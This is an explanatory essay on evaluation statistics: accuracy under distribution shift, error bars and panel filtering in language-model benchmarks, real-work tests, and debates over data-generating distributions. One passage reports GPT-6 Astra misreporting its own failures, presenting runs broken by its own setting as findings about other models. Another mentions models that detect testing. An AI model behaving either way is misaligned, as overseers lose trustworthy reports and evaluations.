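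*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the target can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one $P(Y \mid X)$ there. Otherwise, a procedure that uses only training data and target inputs receives the same data whichever $P(Y \mid X)$ holds in the target, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in at least one case. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which no amount of labelled training data and unlabelled target data is enough to determine which of two features to use.

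Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method that estimates accuracy on the target population from the model's confidence. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The share of target inputs above the same threshold is the estimate. On shifted sets of images and texts, these estimates were two to four times as close to the true accuracy as those of earlier methods. The researchers point out that, by their own theorem, the method must fail for some shifts. A developer can treat a drop in confidence as a reason to investigate, but steady confidence is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

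A small number of target outcomes can resolve much of this uncertainty. Suppose a model is expected to err on 5 per cent of cases, and the developers draw 100 target units at random and observe their outcomes. If they raise an alarm at ten or more errors, they will raise a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time when the error rate is still 5 per cent. If the rate has risen to 20 per cent, they will miss the increase about once in 400 such samples. These figures require no assumption about the shift because the sample comes from the target population, as it does for the estimators that use a probability sample.

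Measuring the error precisely takes more labels than detecting a large change. If a model gets ten of 100 randomly sampled target examples wrong, the 95 per cent interval for its error rate is about 5 to 18 per cent. In the business example, matching the precision of the weighted estimate took about 265 target labels, while the weighted estimate used 1,000 existing labels at no extra cost. Collecting target labels is therefore the only safe option if the weighting assumptions may not hold, though it is more expensive than weighting if they do.

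Guarantees for every class require even more labels. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of possible classes and must include the true class at a stated rate for each class. When the shift is unrestricted, unlabelled inputs cannot determine the right thresholds for including classes in the set. With target labels, the number needed per class grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, and halving the permitted error in the thresholds quadruples it. At 90 per cent coverage and 95 per cent confidence, their procedure needs at least 57 labels per class to give any finite threshold for ten classes. For a hundred classes it needs 79 per class, or 7,900 in total, and the total is much higher if some classes are rare and the developers cannot choose which units to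 label.

Developers can get more from a small labeling budget by combining the two sources. In the example with $W = 0.2$, the range of 0.04 to 0.24 came entirely from the uncovered units, which developers can identify from their inputs. Suppose they label 100 of those units at random and find 20 errors. The estimated mean loss is then $0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, and the range narrows from 20 percentage points to about 3. The figure for the covered units still depends on the relation between inputs and outcomes being unchanged, so it would be prudent to label some of those units too.

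Some outcomes cannot be sampled because they have not happened yet. A bank cannot know which of this year's five-year loans will default until years have passed. Until then, it has to rely on older loans and on its reasons for thinking that new borrowers with the same features will behave like the old ones.

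## Which population does a language model's benchmark score describe?

Developers of language models cannot sample the queries a chatbot will receive next month, so they rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an answer key or a grading rule, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right.

If a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, its score of 86 per cent can describe those 500 questions, a larger population of similar questions, or the tasks that people will bring to the model. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, warns that more questions and tighter confidence intervals only reduce the error in estimating performance on the benchmark's distribution. They do not show whether the result carries over to the conditions of use.

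### Questions as random draws

Most published benchmark scores used to come without a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from an infinite, unobserved population of questions with generating distribution $P$. The model's true score is then its average score over $P$.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right once and wrong the next time. Miller therefore writes the score on question $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$. Here $x_i$ is the model's average score over many attempts at that question, and $\epsilon_i$, with variance $\sigma_i^2$, is the luck of a single attempt. If the model answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

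$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

In Miller's example, $x_i$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. With 500 questions and one answer to each, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Two answers per question cut the variance of the mean score by a third, and four cut it by half. Even with unlimited answers per question, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and only adding questions would reduce it further.

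Some evaluators try to remove the luck by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this. In the same example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so every $x_i$ becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and the standard error for 500 questions returns to 2.2 points, which repeating the questions can no longer reduce.

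The formula also assumes that questions are drawn independently. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a confusing passage lowers the scores on all its questions. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to compare the ordinary standard error with one that treats questions about the same passage as a cluster.

| Benchmark | Questions that belong together | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
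|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | one maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The clustered standard error for DROP is 3.05 times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals published for the Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on reading tests.

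Comparing two models is easier than measuring one, because both can answer the same questions. If they tend to fail on the same ones, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. When the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, using the difference on each question halves the variance of the comparison. (Miller gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how such an analysis can affect the choice between models. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark, and Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on a coding benchmark and on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead has a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero, partly because the coding benchmark has just 164 questions, even though Dreadnought wins on more benchmarks.

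### Two accuracies for one score

Miller's error bars describe the universe of questions, so they are wrong for anyone who cares only about the benchmark itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalized this distinction in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them. Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

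Two models can clearly differ in benchmark accuracy without clearly differing in generalized accuracy. Suppose models A and B answer 200 questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. A gets 160 right and B gets 150. Both are right on 130 questions, only A is right on 30, and only B is right on 20. A's benchmark accuracy is exactly 5 points higher, with no uncertainty. The difference across the wider universe of questions is uncertain. If the models were equally accurate there, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in generalized accuracy runs from about −2 to +12 points.

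NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that such pairs can occur, because the intervals for generalized accuracy also allow for the choice of questions. In Miller's notation, the variance of benchmark accuracy contains only the luck of the answers, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/(nK)$, and leaves out $\mathrm{Var}(x)$. The example with 500 questions of evenly spread difficulty gives these standard errors in percentage points:

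| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, gives the values in the generalized accuracy column, but intervals based on it are too wide for benchmark accuracy. A developer checking whether an update has broken anything on a fixed in-house test set can therefore detect smaller changes than the formula suggests, provided that the model answers each question several times.

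Keller and colleagues also fit a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, treating the difficulties as random. When its assumptions held, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple data tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, results for the same question were more consistent, but questions differed more from one another. To estimate generalized accuracy better, an evaluator should therefore add new questions to the table task, whereas repeating questions would help more on the logic task.

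### Is there a wider universe?

Generalized accuracy is a model's accuracy on questions similar to the benchmark's, but nobody drew the benchmark from a list of such questions. People wrote its questions or collected them from exams, and then discarded some. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, observe that the person who assembles a benchmark implicitly constructs the universe of similar questions. One can always define a distribution from which the chosen mixture of, for example, mathematics and reading questions would be independent draws. That distribution is easy to interpret when a program generates arithmetic problems, because the program can generate more. It is much vaguer when a few experts wrote 200 questions, because the universe is then whatever those experts might have written on another occasion.

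The experts also tend to word their questions alike. Jo and Wilson treat wording as a separate stage of sampling, because each question has many natural phrasings and the benchmark contains only one. They ran seven small open models on eight tasks, with the original wording and with many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the original wording was systematically too high or too low, by up to 15 percentage points. The direction varied by model. On a rhyming task, the original wording gave one Llama model too low a score and a Qwen and a Gemma model too high a score, so it could change their ranking.

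These models had one to seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Jo and Wilson found the same kind of bias in GPT-4.1, though on fewer tasks. Researchers at Princeton University report in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that agents built on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still fail when an instruction was rephrased. Miller's standard errors don't account for this effect of wording. One author's style affects every question in a benchmark, so it acts like the shared shocks described earlier.

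It is also hard to say in what respect new questions should be similar to the original ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty ratings that question writers assigned were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the 22 models. New questions that experts consider equally hard might therefore be much easier or harder for the models. Something similar happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test set. An interval for generalized accuracy is best read as a lower bound on how much a score might change if other people wrote new questions of the same kind.

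### What the builders left out

A wider population does exist for some benchmarks, because their builders started with a large pool and kept part of it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely reused benchmarks of this kind in November 2026. Most of them test link prediction (guessing missing connections in a network) or recommendation (guessing which items a user will choose). They show what can happen to a ranking when a benchmark covers only part of a population, though they do not test chatbots.

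Seven of the ten benchmarks left out between 20 and 99.97 per cent of the units in their original pools. A benchmark of citations between papers left out the smallest share, and Amazon-Book left out the largest. Amazon-Book's units are user-item pairs, and its builders kept only users and items with enough interactions. The percentages count different kinds of units, so they cannot be used to rank the benchmarks by quality. Li could not calculate a share for the other three because the original pool is unavailable or does not match the released data. The documentation for five of the ten did not fully describe their restrictions.

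Let $W$ be the share that a benchmark excludes, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between two models' mean scores. Write $\Delta_O$ for the difference on the units kept, $\Delta_U$ for the difference on those excluded, and $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ for the difference on all of them. When the builders removed whole queries, and the score is an average over queries,

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = (1 - W)\,\Delta_O + W\,\Delta_U.$$

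Suppose one model leads another by 2 points on the benchmark. If the builders excluded a fifth of the queries, the lead reverses on the full population only if the model trails by more than 8 points on the excluded ones. If they excluded nine tenths, trailing by 0.23 points is enough to reverse it. The benchmark measures only $\Delta_O$, so, as with the earlier bounds for uncovered units, more testing on the kept queries does not narrow the range of possible results on the excluded ones.

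Li could measure $\Delta_U$ for WN18RR, a link prediction benchmark built from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, because WordNet still contains everything that the benchmark omits. For each query, a model ranks candidate meanings for a missing link. On average, the benchmark omitted 63 per cent of the possible candidates. Li trained five models on the larger network, added a baseline that ranks candidates by popularity, and compared all 15 pairs with and without the missing candidates. The score was the share of wrong candidates ranked below the right answer. The identity holds for this score when the builders removed candidates within a query, with a small extra term for differences in $W$ between queries.

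Only one pair reversed. DistMult led ConvE by 0.6 points on the benchmark's candidates, and ConvE led by 1.0 point on the full set. The excluded meanings have fewer links than those in the benchmark. When Li reweighted them to match the benchmark's number of links, DistMult led by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. DistMult also led on both sets of candidates under a different score, the mean reciprocal rank, which mostly rewards a model for ranking the right answer at or near the top. Li did not adjust the intervals for the 15 comparisons. Leaving out most of a population changed the ranking very little in the one case where Li could check, and whether it changed at all depended on the score and the target population.

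### Models that vote on the questions

Builders of language model benchmarks often decide which questions to keep by testing them on existing models. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, dropped questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps programming tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved.

A panel model's own vote can lower its score but never raise it. The vote matters only when the other members' votes leave a question right at the threshold. The builders then drop the question if the model solves it and keep it if the model fails. Li measured this penalty on stored results by comparing a member's score with what it would have scored if an outside model had voted in its place. On BigCodeBench, the penalty was 4.07 points with a panel of 8 models and 0.39 points with 96.

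Part of the penalty also applies to answers that were not counted as votes. When members of an eight-model panel answered the same programming tasks in another prompt format, they still lost 1.24 points. When four of the eight came from one family of models, non-voting models from that family lost about 0.66 points relative to comparable models outside it. A larger panel reduces the penalty for a model's own vote, but the part due to panel members from the same family did not shrink in the same way.

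MMLU-Pro allows a rough check of whether the choice of questions changes how systems rank, because many of its questions come from an older benchmark, MMLU, on which many models have stored results. Li compared 75 systems on all the MMLU questions and on those that MMLU-Pro kept. Of the 2,775 pairs of systems, 261 changed order between the two sets, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. Most of the 261 were pairs of weak systems that scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30 per cent on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random subsets produced.

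When Li added systems derived from the panel's models, 36 reversals were too large to attribute to chance. In all 36, the system that fell behind descended from Llama 2, the family that supplied four of the panel's eight models. Human reviewers also removed questions from MMLU-Pro, and their effect cannot be separated from the panel's. Still, questions like those in MMLU-Pro are partly defined by being hard for eight particular models that are now old. This matters little when comparing two much stronger models from other families, but it matters more when reading the score as the share of knowledge questions that a model can answer.

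### The tasks that people bring

A benchmark's mix of questions is usually very different from the mix that users ask. Data on what users ask is becoming available. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a tool from the research group Epoch AI for exploring how people use ChatGPT, built on metadata from 8.3 million messages. Researchers can use such data to reweight a benchmark score to reflect actual use. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, estimate a model's accuracy separately for each kind of question and show how to combine the results in the proportions found in use.

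Suppose a benchmark is 60 per cent mathematics, 20 per cent programming and 20 per cent writing, and a model succeeds on 90, 80 and 50 per cent of the questions in each category, respectively. Its score is 80 per cent. If users' requests are 10 per cent mathematics, 10 per cent programming and 80 per cent writing, the score reweighted to match those requests is 57 per cent.

The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that within each kind of question the model does as well on users' requests as on the benchmark. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested their estimates for separate kinds of question on eight benchmarks, but they offer only a theoretical argument for reweighting to real use. Jo and Wilson's findings about wording make the assumption doubtful, since users word their requests differently from benchmark questions. Users also bring long or vague tasks that have no counterpart in the benchmark.

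An average can also hide differences that matter in use. The Princeton researchers compare an agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails unpredictably. Suppose both succeed 70 per cent of the time, so that a benchmark that runs each task once gives them the same score. In Miller's terms, all the variance in the first agent's scores is between questions, and all the variance in the second's is between answers to the same question. A user who can recognise a wrong result and retry once gets a correct one from the second agent 91 per cent of the time. The first agent stays at 70 per cent, but its user can learn which tasks to give to someone else.

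### Evaluations built from real work

Another approach is to build the test from actual work, which requires deciding whose work counts. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the consultancy SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks, supplied by 14 partners in fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. The benchmark deliberately excludes government and real estate. Kan and colleagues criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of economic output, because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields. Leaving fields out makes sense for tracking the value of the strongest models, but an economist who wants to know how much of the whole economy's work AI can do needs the excluded fields. For either purpose, no known random procedure links the tasks within each field to the field's work as a whole.

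Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. They tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. A score of 100 would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, so a task scored at 65 still counts as failed. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

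Benchmarks had given the same two models similar scores, but which model led depended on the benchmarks included. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's tasks in November 2026, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on the tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2 at 174 on the index, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have gained roughly eight points over GPT-6 Astra. Yet it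 scored the same 65 per cent on the tasks as GPT-6 Astra had. If the tasks and grading were comparable in both rounds, a real improvement on benchmarks brought no visible improvement on this work.

One likely reason is that the two sets of tasks test different skills. Most benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that call for judgment. Developers may also train models to do well on the benchmarks. Chance is another possible explanation because there are so few tasks. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95 per cent interval for the average gap would run from about 0 to 34 points. This interval applies to work like Epoch's in general. On the tasks that Epoch graded, the gap was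 17 points, and the only uncertainty comes from random variation between attempts and any inconsistency in grading.

Epoch has also changed the population it tests. It removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Like the panel votes behind MMLU-Pro, this change filters test items by model output. It makes the average lower than it would be for all the work Epoch used to do by hand. If 11 remaining tasks average 65 per cent and the removed one would score 100, the average over all 12 is about 68.

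The Remote Labor Index is a larger collection of real work, with 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent automated 2.5 per cent of the projects. GPT-5, a model from 2025, automated 1.7 per cent while scoring 57 to 58 per cent on a set of cognitive tests. These figures are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the large gap shows that a model's score on one population may be a poor guide to its score on another.

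If a model detects that it is being tested, its score is weaker evidence of how it will perform in use, even if the test is made of real tasks. The model may handle the same task differently when a customer brings it.

Records of actual use avoid this problem. A company can draw a probability sample of last month's requests and have people grade the model's answers. Grading them is hard because users' requests come without an answer key. NIST (2026), drawing on three workshops and a literature review, reports repeated calls for guidance on field studies and on monitoring incidents after release. The population of requests may also change in response to the model. If people bring harder tasks to a model that did well on last month's, next month's sample could show a lower success rate even though the model is as good as before.

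## Does a generating distribution exist at all?

Nobody drew a benchmark's questions from a list of all similar questions, so whoever defines that wider set partly invents it. The same doubt applies to every generating distribution. Firms, patients and borrowers can be counted, but nobody has observed the distribution $P$ that supposedly produced them. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* that no such distribution exists for predictions about people. The revised version, *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, appeared at the FAccT conference in 2026.

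### Two defaults among three borrowers

A "true distribution" might be a count over a real population. For example, we could record the attributes of everyone in the UK over ten years and whether they committed a crime in the following year, and define $P(Y \mid X = x)$ as the share of offenders among people with attributes $x$. A dataset of a few thousand of these people could then be a sample from this distribution.

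This stops working when there are many attributes. Twenty-five yes-or-no attributes divide the UK's roughly 55 million adults into 33.5 million possible groups, so the average group has fewer than two people. In a group of one, the share is either 0 or 1. The shares also depend on the period, because counting over twenty years instead of ten could change a share from 0 to a half, and nothing makes ten years the right choice.

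Höltgen and Williamson give the example of a lender with millions of past and future borrowers, of whom only three combine a very high income with otherwise favourable attributes. Two of the three default, so the "true" probability of default for such borrowers is 2/3. If there were a fourth who repaid, it would be 1/2. A lender would be foolish to refuse people like this because of three cases, when people with high incomes generally default less. A model that reproduced the default rates exactly would therefore be a worse guide than one that smoothed them.

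Independent draws from a distribution also amount to sampling with replacement, so the same case can turn up again. But a borrower who defaulted on a loan in 2019 will not take out that loan again. Suppose two of three borrowers default, and both are in the past. The only borrower still to come will repay, so the "true" default rate of 2/3 would mislead a lender.

The obvious reply is that $P$ describes chances rather than counts. On this view, some mechanism gives each such borrower, say, a 3 per cent chance of default, and two defaults among three borrowers were bad luck. This is the superpopulation approach, and Puts and colleagues explicitly assume that a true statistical model generates each outcome from the features plus random error. This version predicts unstable shares, so they are no objection to it.

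Höltgen and Williamson object that nothing in the world determines the 3 per cent. Quantum physics does not supply the figure, since it is compatible with a deterministic universe and nobody could calculate a borrower's chances from it. The figure also depends on which attributes someone records. A person's risk of lung cancer changes depending on whether they are grouped with people of the same age, smokers of that age, or smokers of that age with the same diet. With enough attributes, the group contains only that person. Philosophers call this dependence on the choice of group the reference class problem.

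Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, finds it remarkable how little statisticians discuss what the probabilities in their models mean. A model of the weather might contain a correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on 24 September 2020. Each of those temperatures occurs only once, so reading the correlation as a frequency requires imagining the whole history of the Earth's weather repeated many times. Dawid considers this closer to science fiction than to science.

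### One year of data or four

Höltgen and Williamson used US census data to test how much a model's predictions depend on the years its training data cover. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained pairs of models, one on half of the 2017 data and the other on the same cases plus half of the data from each of the years 2014 to 2016, and compared each pair's predictions for 2018. For tuned models, about 10 per cent of the predictions differed by at least 10 per cent, while accuracy barely changed.

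If each person had a true probability of earning that much, at least one of the two predictions would be wrong wherever they differed, and overall accuracy does not show which. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the years. The partner model had about four times as much training data, which would change some predictions even if all the data came from 2017. The setup description includes no control pair trained on the same years. Predictions also vary between models trained on identical data. Höltgen and Williamson cite work on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis in which models with nearly the same loss often differed by 20 to 40 percentage points on individual cases.

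Someone who believes in a true distribution would expect all this, because two imperfect estimates of one quantity usually differ. To test whether the years matter, one could train two pairs of models on equally large samples. In the first pair, one model would be trained on data from a single year and the other on data from four. In the second, the models would be trained on separate samples from the same year. If the first pair disagreed more than the second, and continued to do so as the samples grew, the choice of years would be the likely cause.

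### Learning from an urn

Machine learning models find patterns that hold in new data. Höltgen and Williamson think that a count of real cases can explain this without a true distribution. They think that people who infer a true distribution from these stable patterns are repeating Adolphe Quetelet's nineteenth-century reasoning in finer detail. Quetelet was struck by how little crime rates changed from year to year, and he explained them by an abstract "average man".

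Suppose a model misjudges two of six loans, and someone draws three of the six to check it. Of the 20 possible draws, 12 contain exactly one mistake, so the error rate is one third both among the loans drawn and among those left. Four draws contain both mistakes. The other four contain neither, so the model looks perfect but is wrong on two of the three remaining loans. With 2,000 loans, 200 mistakes and draws of 1,000, the error rates of the two halves differ by more than 3 percentage points in only about 2 per cent of the possible draws. All these figures come from counting combinations, without using probability.

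If all draws count equally, the urn also gives the margin of error derived earlier for a separate target population, with the variance of the losses in the whole urn in place of $\sigma^2$.

That calculation holds for a model fixed in advance. Developers choose a model by looking at the training cases, so the theorem of Höltgen and Williamson has to cover every model they might have chosen. The urn contains $l + k$ cases with yes-or-no outcomes, and the developers draw a training set of $l$ of them without replacement. $\Lambda$ is the set of available models, and $\alpha$ stands for one of them. Its error rate is $v_{tr}(\alpha)$ on the training set and $u'(\alpha)$ on the remaining $k$ cases. The number $h$ is the VC dimension of $\Lambda$, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on nine features, $h = 10$. If $k \ge l > 2/\varepsilon$,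 then

$$\mu\Big[\sup_{\alpha \in \Lambda}\big|u'(\alpha) - v_{tr}(\alpha)\big| > \varepsilon\Big] < 9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 l}{4}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the developers will tolerate between the two error rates, "sup" selects the model with the largest gap, and $\mu$ is the share of all possible draws of $l$ cases.

The proof uses a hypothetical test set of $l$ cases drawn from the remaining $k$. Whenever some model's error rate on the remaining cases differs from its training error by more than $\varepsilon$, its error rate on at least half of the possible test sets differs from its training error by more than $\varepsilon/2$. This contributes a factor of 2. The models in $\Lambda$, however many there are, can label the $2l$ training and test cases in fewer than $1.5\,(2l)^h/h!$ different ways. For each labeling, less than a fraction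 $3\exp(-\varepsilon^2 l/4)$ of the ways to split the $2l$ cases in half produce error rates that differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Multiplying 2, 1.5 and 3 gives the constant 9.

Most of this comes from a theorem published in 1982 by Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, which bounds the gap between a model's training error and its error under a distribution. Höltgen and Williamson replaced the distribution with the $k$ remaining cases and adapted the step in the proof that introduces the test set. The right-hand side of their bound is the same as Vapnik's.

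If the remaining cases are the target population $U$, then $u'$ is the model's mean loss $R_U$, and the bound relates the training cases to the target cases without using $P$. Learning theorists call this setting transductive learning. Its aim is to label a specific set of cases rather than to find a rule for all the cases that might arise.

With $h = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $l = 200{,}000$, the bound is about 0.00013. In all but about one in 7,000 draws, no linear classifier on the nine features has a training error more than 5 points from its error on the remaining cases. With $l = 100{,}000$ the bound is about $2 \times 10^{20}$, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 185,000 training cases. Vapnik's version is equally loose, so looseness is no reason to prefer the distribution. The condition $k \ge l$ also rules out a clinic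 that trains on 200,000 old records and wants predictions for its next 100 patients.

### Is the past a typical draw?

The theorem's guarantee holds for nearly all draws from the urn. To apply it, a lender has to put past and future loans in the same urn and treat the past ones as the draw. But the past loans were selected by date, not at random. Suppose a model errs on 5 per cent of 200,000 past loans and, after a recession, on 15 per cent of the next 200,000. Only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to divide the 400,000 loans in half give a gap this large, but the division into past and future is one of them, so the theorem, though still true, does not help the lender.

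The lender needs a reason to think that the past is a typical draw. Statisticians express a similar idea as exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Höltgen and Williamson note that the share $\mu$ becomes a probability if every draw is equally probable, and they regard equal probability as an extra assumption. Conformal prediction in its basic form also assumes exchangeability, and they mention it as work that does not assume a true distribution.

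Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent sampling from a fixed $P$, but the two are closely related. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes has the same probabilities as one produced by picking a rate at random and then drawing outcomes independently at that rate. Anyone who accepts exchangeability for all future cases can therefore reason as if a distribution existed.

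Another of Höltgen and Williamson's experiments is evidence that the assumption fails for income data. They trained models on random subsets of the 2014 data from the four largest states and tested them on later years. Performance fell each year, whereas if the years were interchangeable, performance would have gone up and down. One likely reason for the decline is that pay rises with inflation while the $50,000 threshold stays fixed. A slow decline could still leave the gap below 5 points for several years, so the theorem's conclusion might hold for that long even though the assumption behind it fails.

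Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, concedes the point for a related result. Suppose a model's predicted probabilities are 20 percentage points too high on average across a population. By Höltgen's bound, at most about 10 per cent of samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 5 points, and at most 0.4 per cent of samples of 500. Good past performance is therefore evidence of good future performance, but only if past and future cases can be regarded as drawn from one population. Höltgen adds that this depends on having a reason to believe the sample is unbiased, and does not claim to have solved the problem of induction.

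Design-based estimators don't need to assume that every draw is equally likely, because statisticians ensure this by drawing labelled units at random from the target population. Nobody can yet draw next year's units, so removing the distribution from the theory leaves the hardest assumption in place. But it is now an assumption about real cases, and people can partly check it by comparing earlier years with later ones.

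### A distribution that need not be real

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Höltgen and Williamson, but statisticians were defending imaginary populations long before their paper. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces the idea to Student, the inventor of the $t$-test, who in 1908 assumed a sample from an indefinitely large population and added in a footnote that this population "need not actually exist". The economist Trygve Haavelmo wrote of hypothetical infinite populations in 1944, and econometricians have mostly followed him. The title of Hartley and Sielken's 1975 paper calls the superpopulation a "viewpoint".

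On this defence, a distribution is a device for calculation that can be useful without being real. *Random Variables aren't Random* (2025) treats the infinite population of the statistician R. A. Fisher as a mathematical approximation to a finite one, as a smooth curve approximates a bar chart of real values. *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling* (2019) proposes replacing the infinite population with finite urns and considers all the possible samples at once, which avoids having to imagine repeating a study forever. Höltgen and Williamson's count of draws follows the same idea.

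Survey statisticians have the clearest example of a model that works without being true. Gregoire's *Design-based and model-based inference in survey sampling* quotes Särndal, Swensson and Wretman's textbook as authoritative. According to the textbook, a finite population may look as if a model had generated it, but "the assumption is never made that the population was really generated" that way. For example, a poor model makes the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described in 1976, less precise but does not bias it.

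This defence depends on the random sample, which protects the estimate from a false model. Most users of machine learning have no such sample from their target population, so if the model is wrong, the predictions are too. As Royall stressed in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, even someone who cares only about a finite population then has to predict the unobserved units. That requires some link between the observed units and the others. A superpopulation model or exchangeability can supply this link, but neither is true by convention.

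### Causes that keep operating

Some generating processes are more than a theoretical device. A bolt machine is a physical object whose owner can run it again under nearly the same conditions, watch the share of defective bolts settle down, and change that share by replacing a worn part. Dawid regards infinite populations as an idealisation, since none exist, but thinks the idea largely works for repeated trials under identical conditions, such as coin tosses. Höltgen and Williamson accept distributions as a useful idealisation in stable settings of this kind, including gambling devices and programs that generate random numbers.

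They still deny that a roulette wheel has true probabilities. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that improved predictions of where the ball would land, and they used it in casinos. The usual odds therefore describe what people can predict without such a device. The same is presumably true of bolts, because an engineer who measured the temperature of the steel could forecast each one better. But the owner asked about the long-run share of defects across many bolts, and a stable process can have a dependable defect rate even if no single bolt has a true probability of being defective.

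A population of firms or borrowers also has causes, and the dispute is about whether those causes are stable enough for one distribution to describe the population. Gregoire quotes the statistician T. M. F. Smith's view that models in the strict scientific sense, which allow repeated measurement, do not exist in much of social science. For example, nobody can rerun last year's economy to measure how often a given firm would fail.

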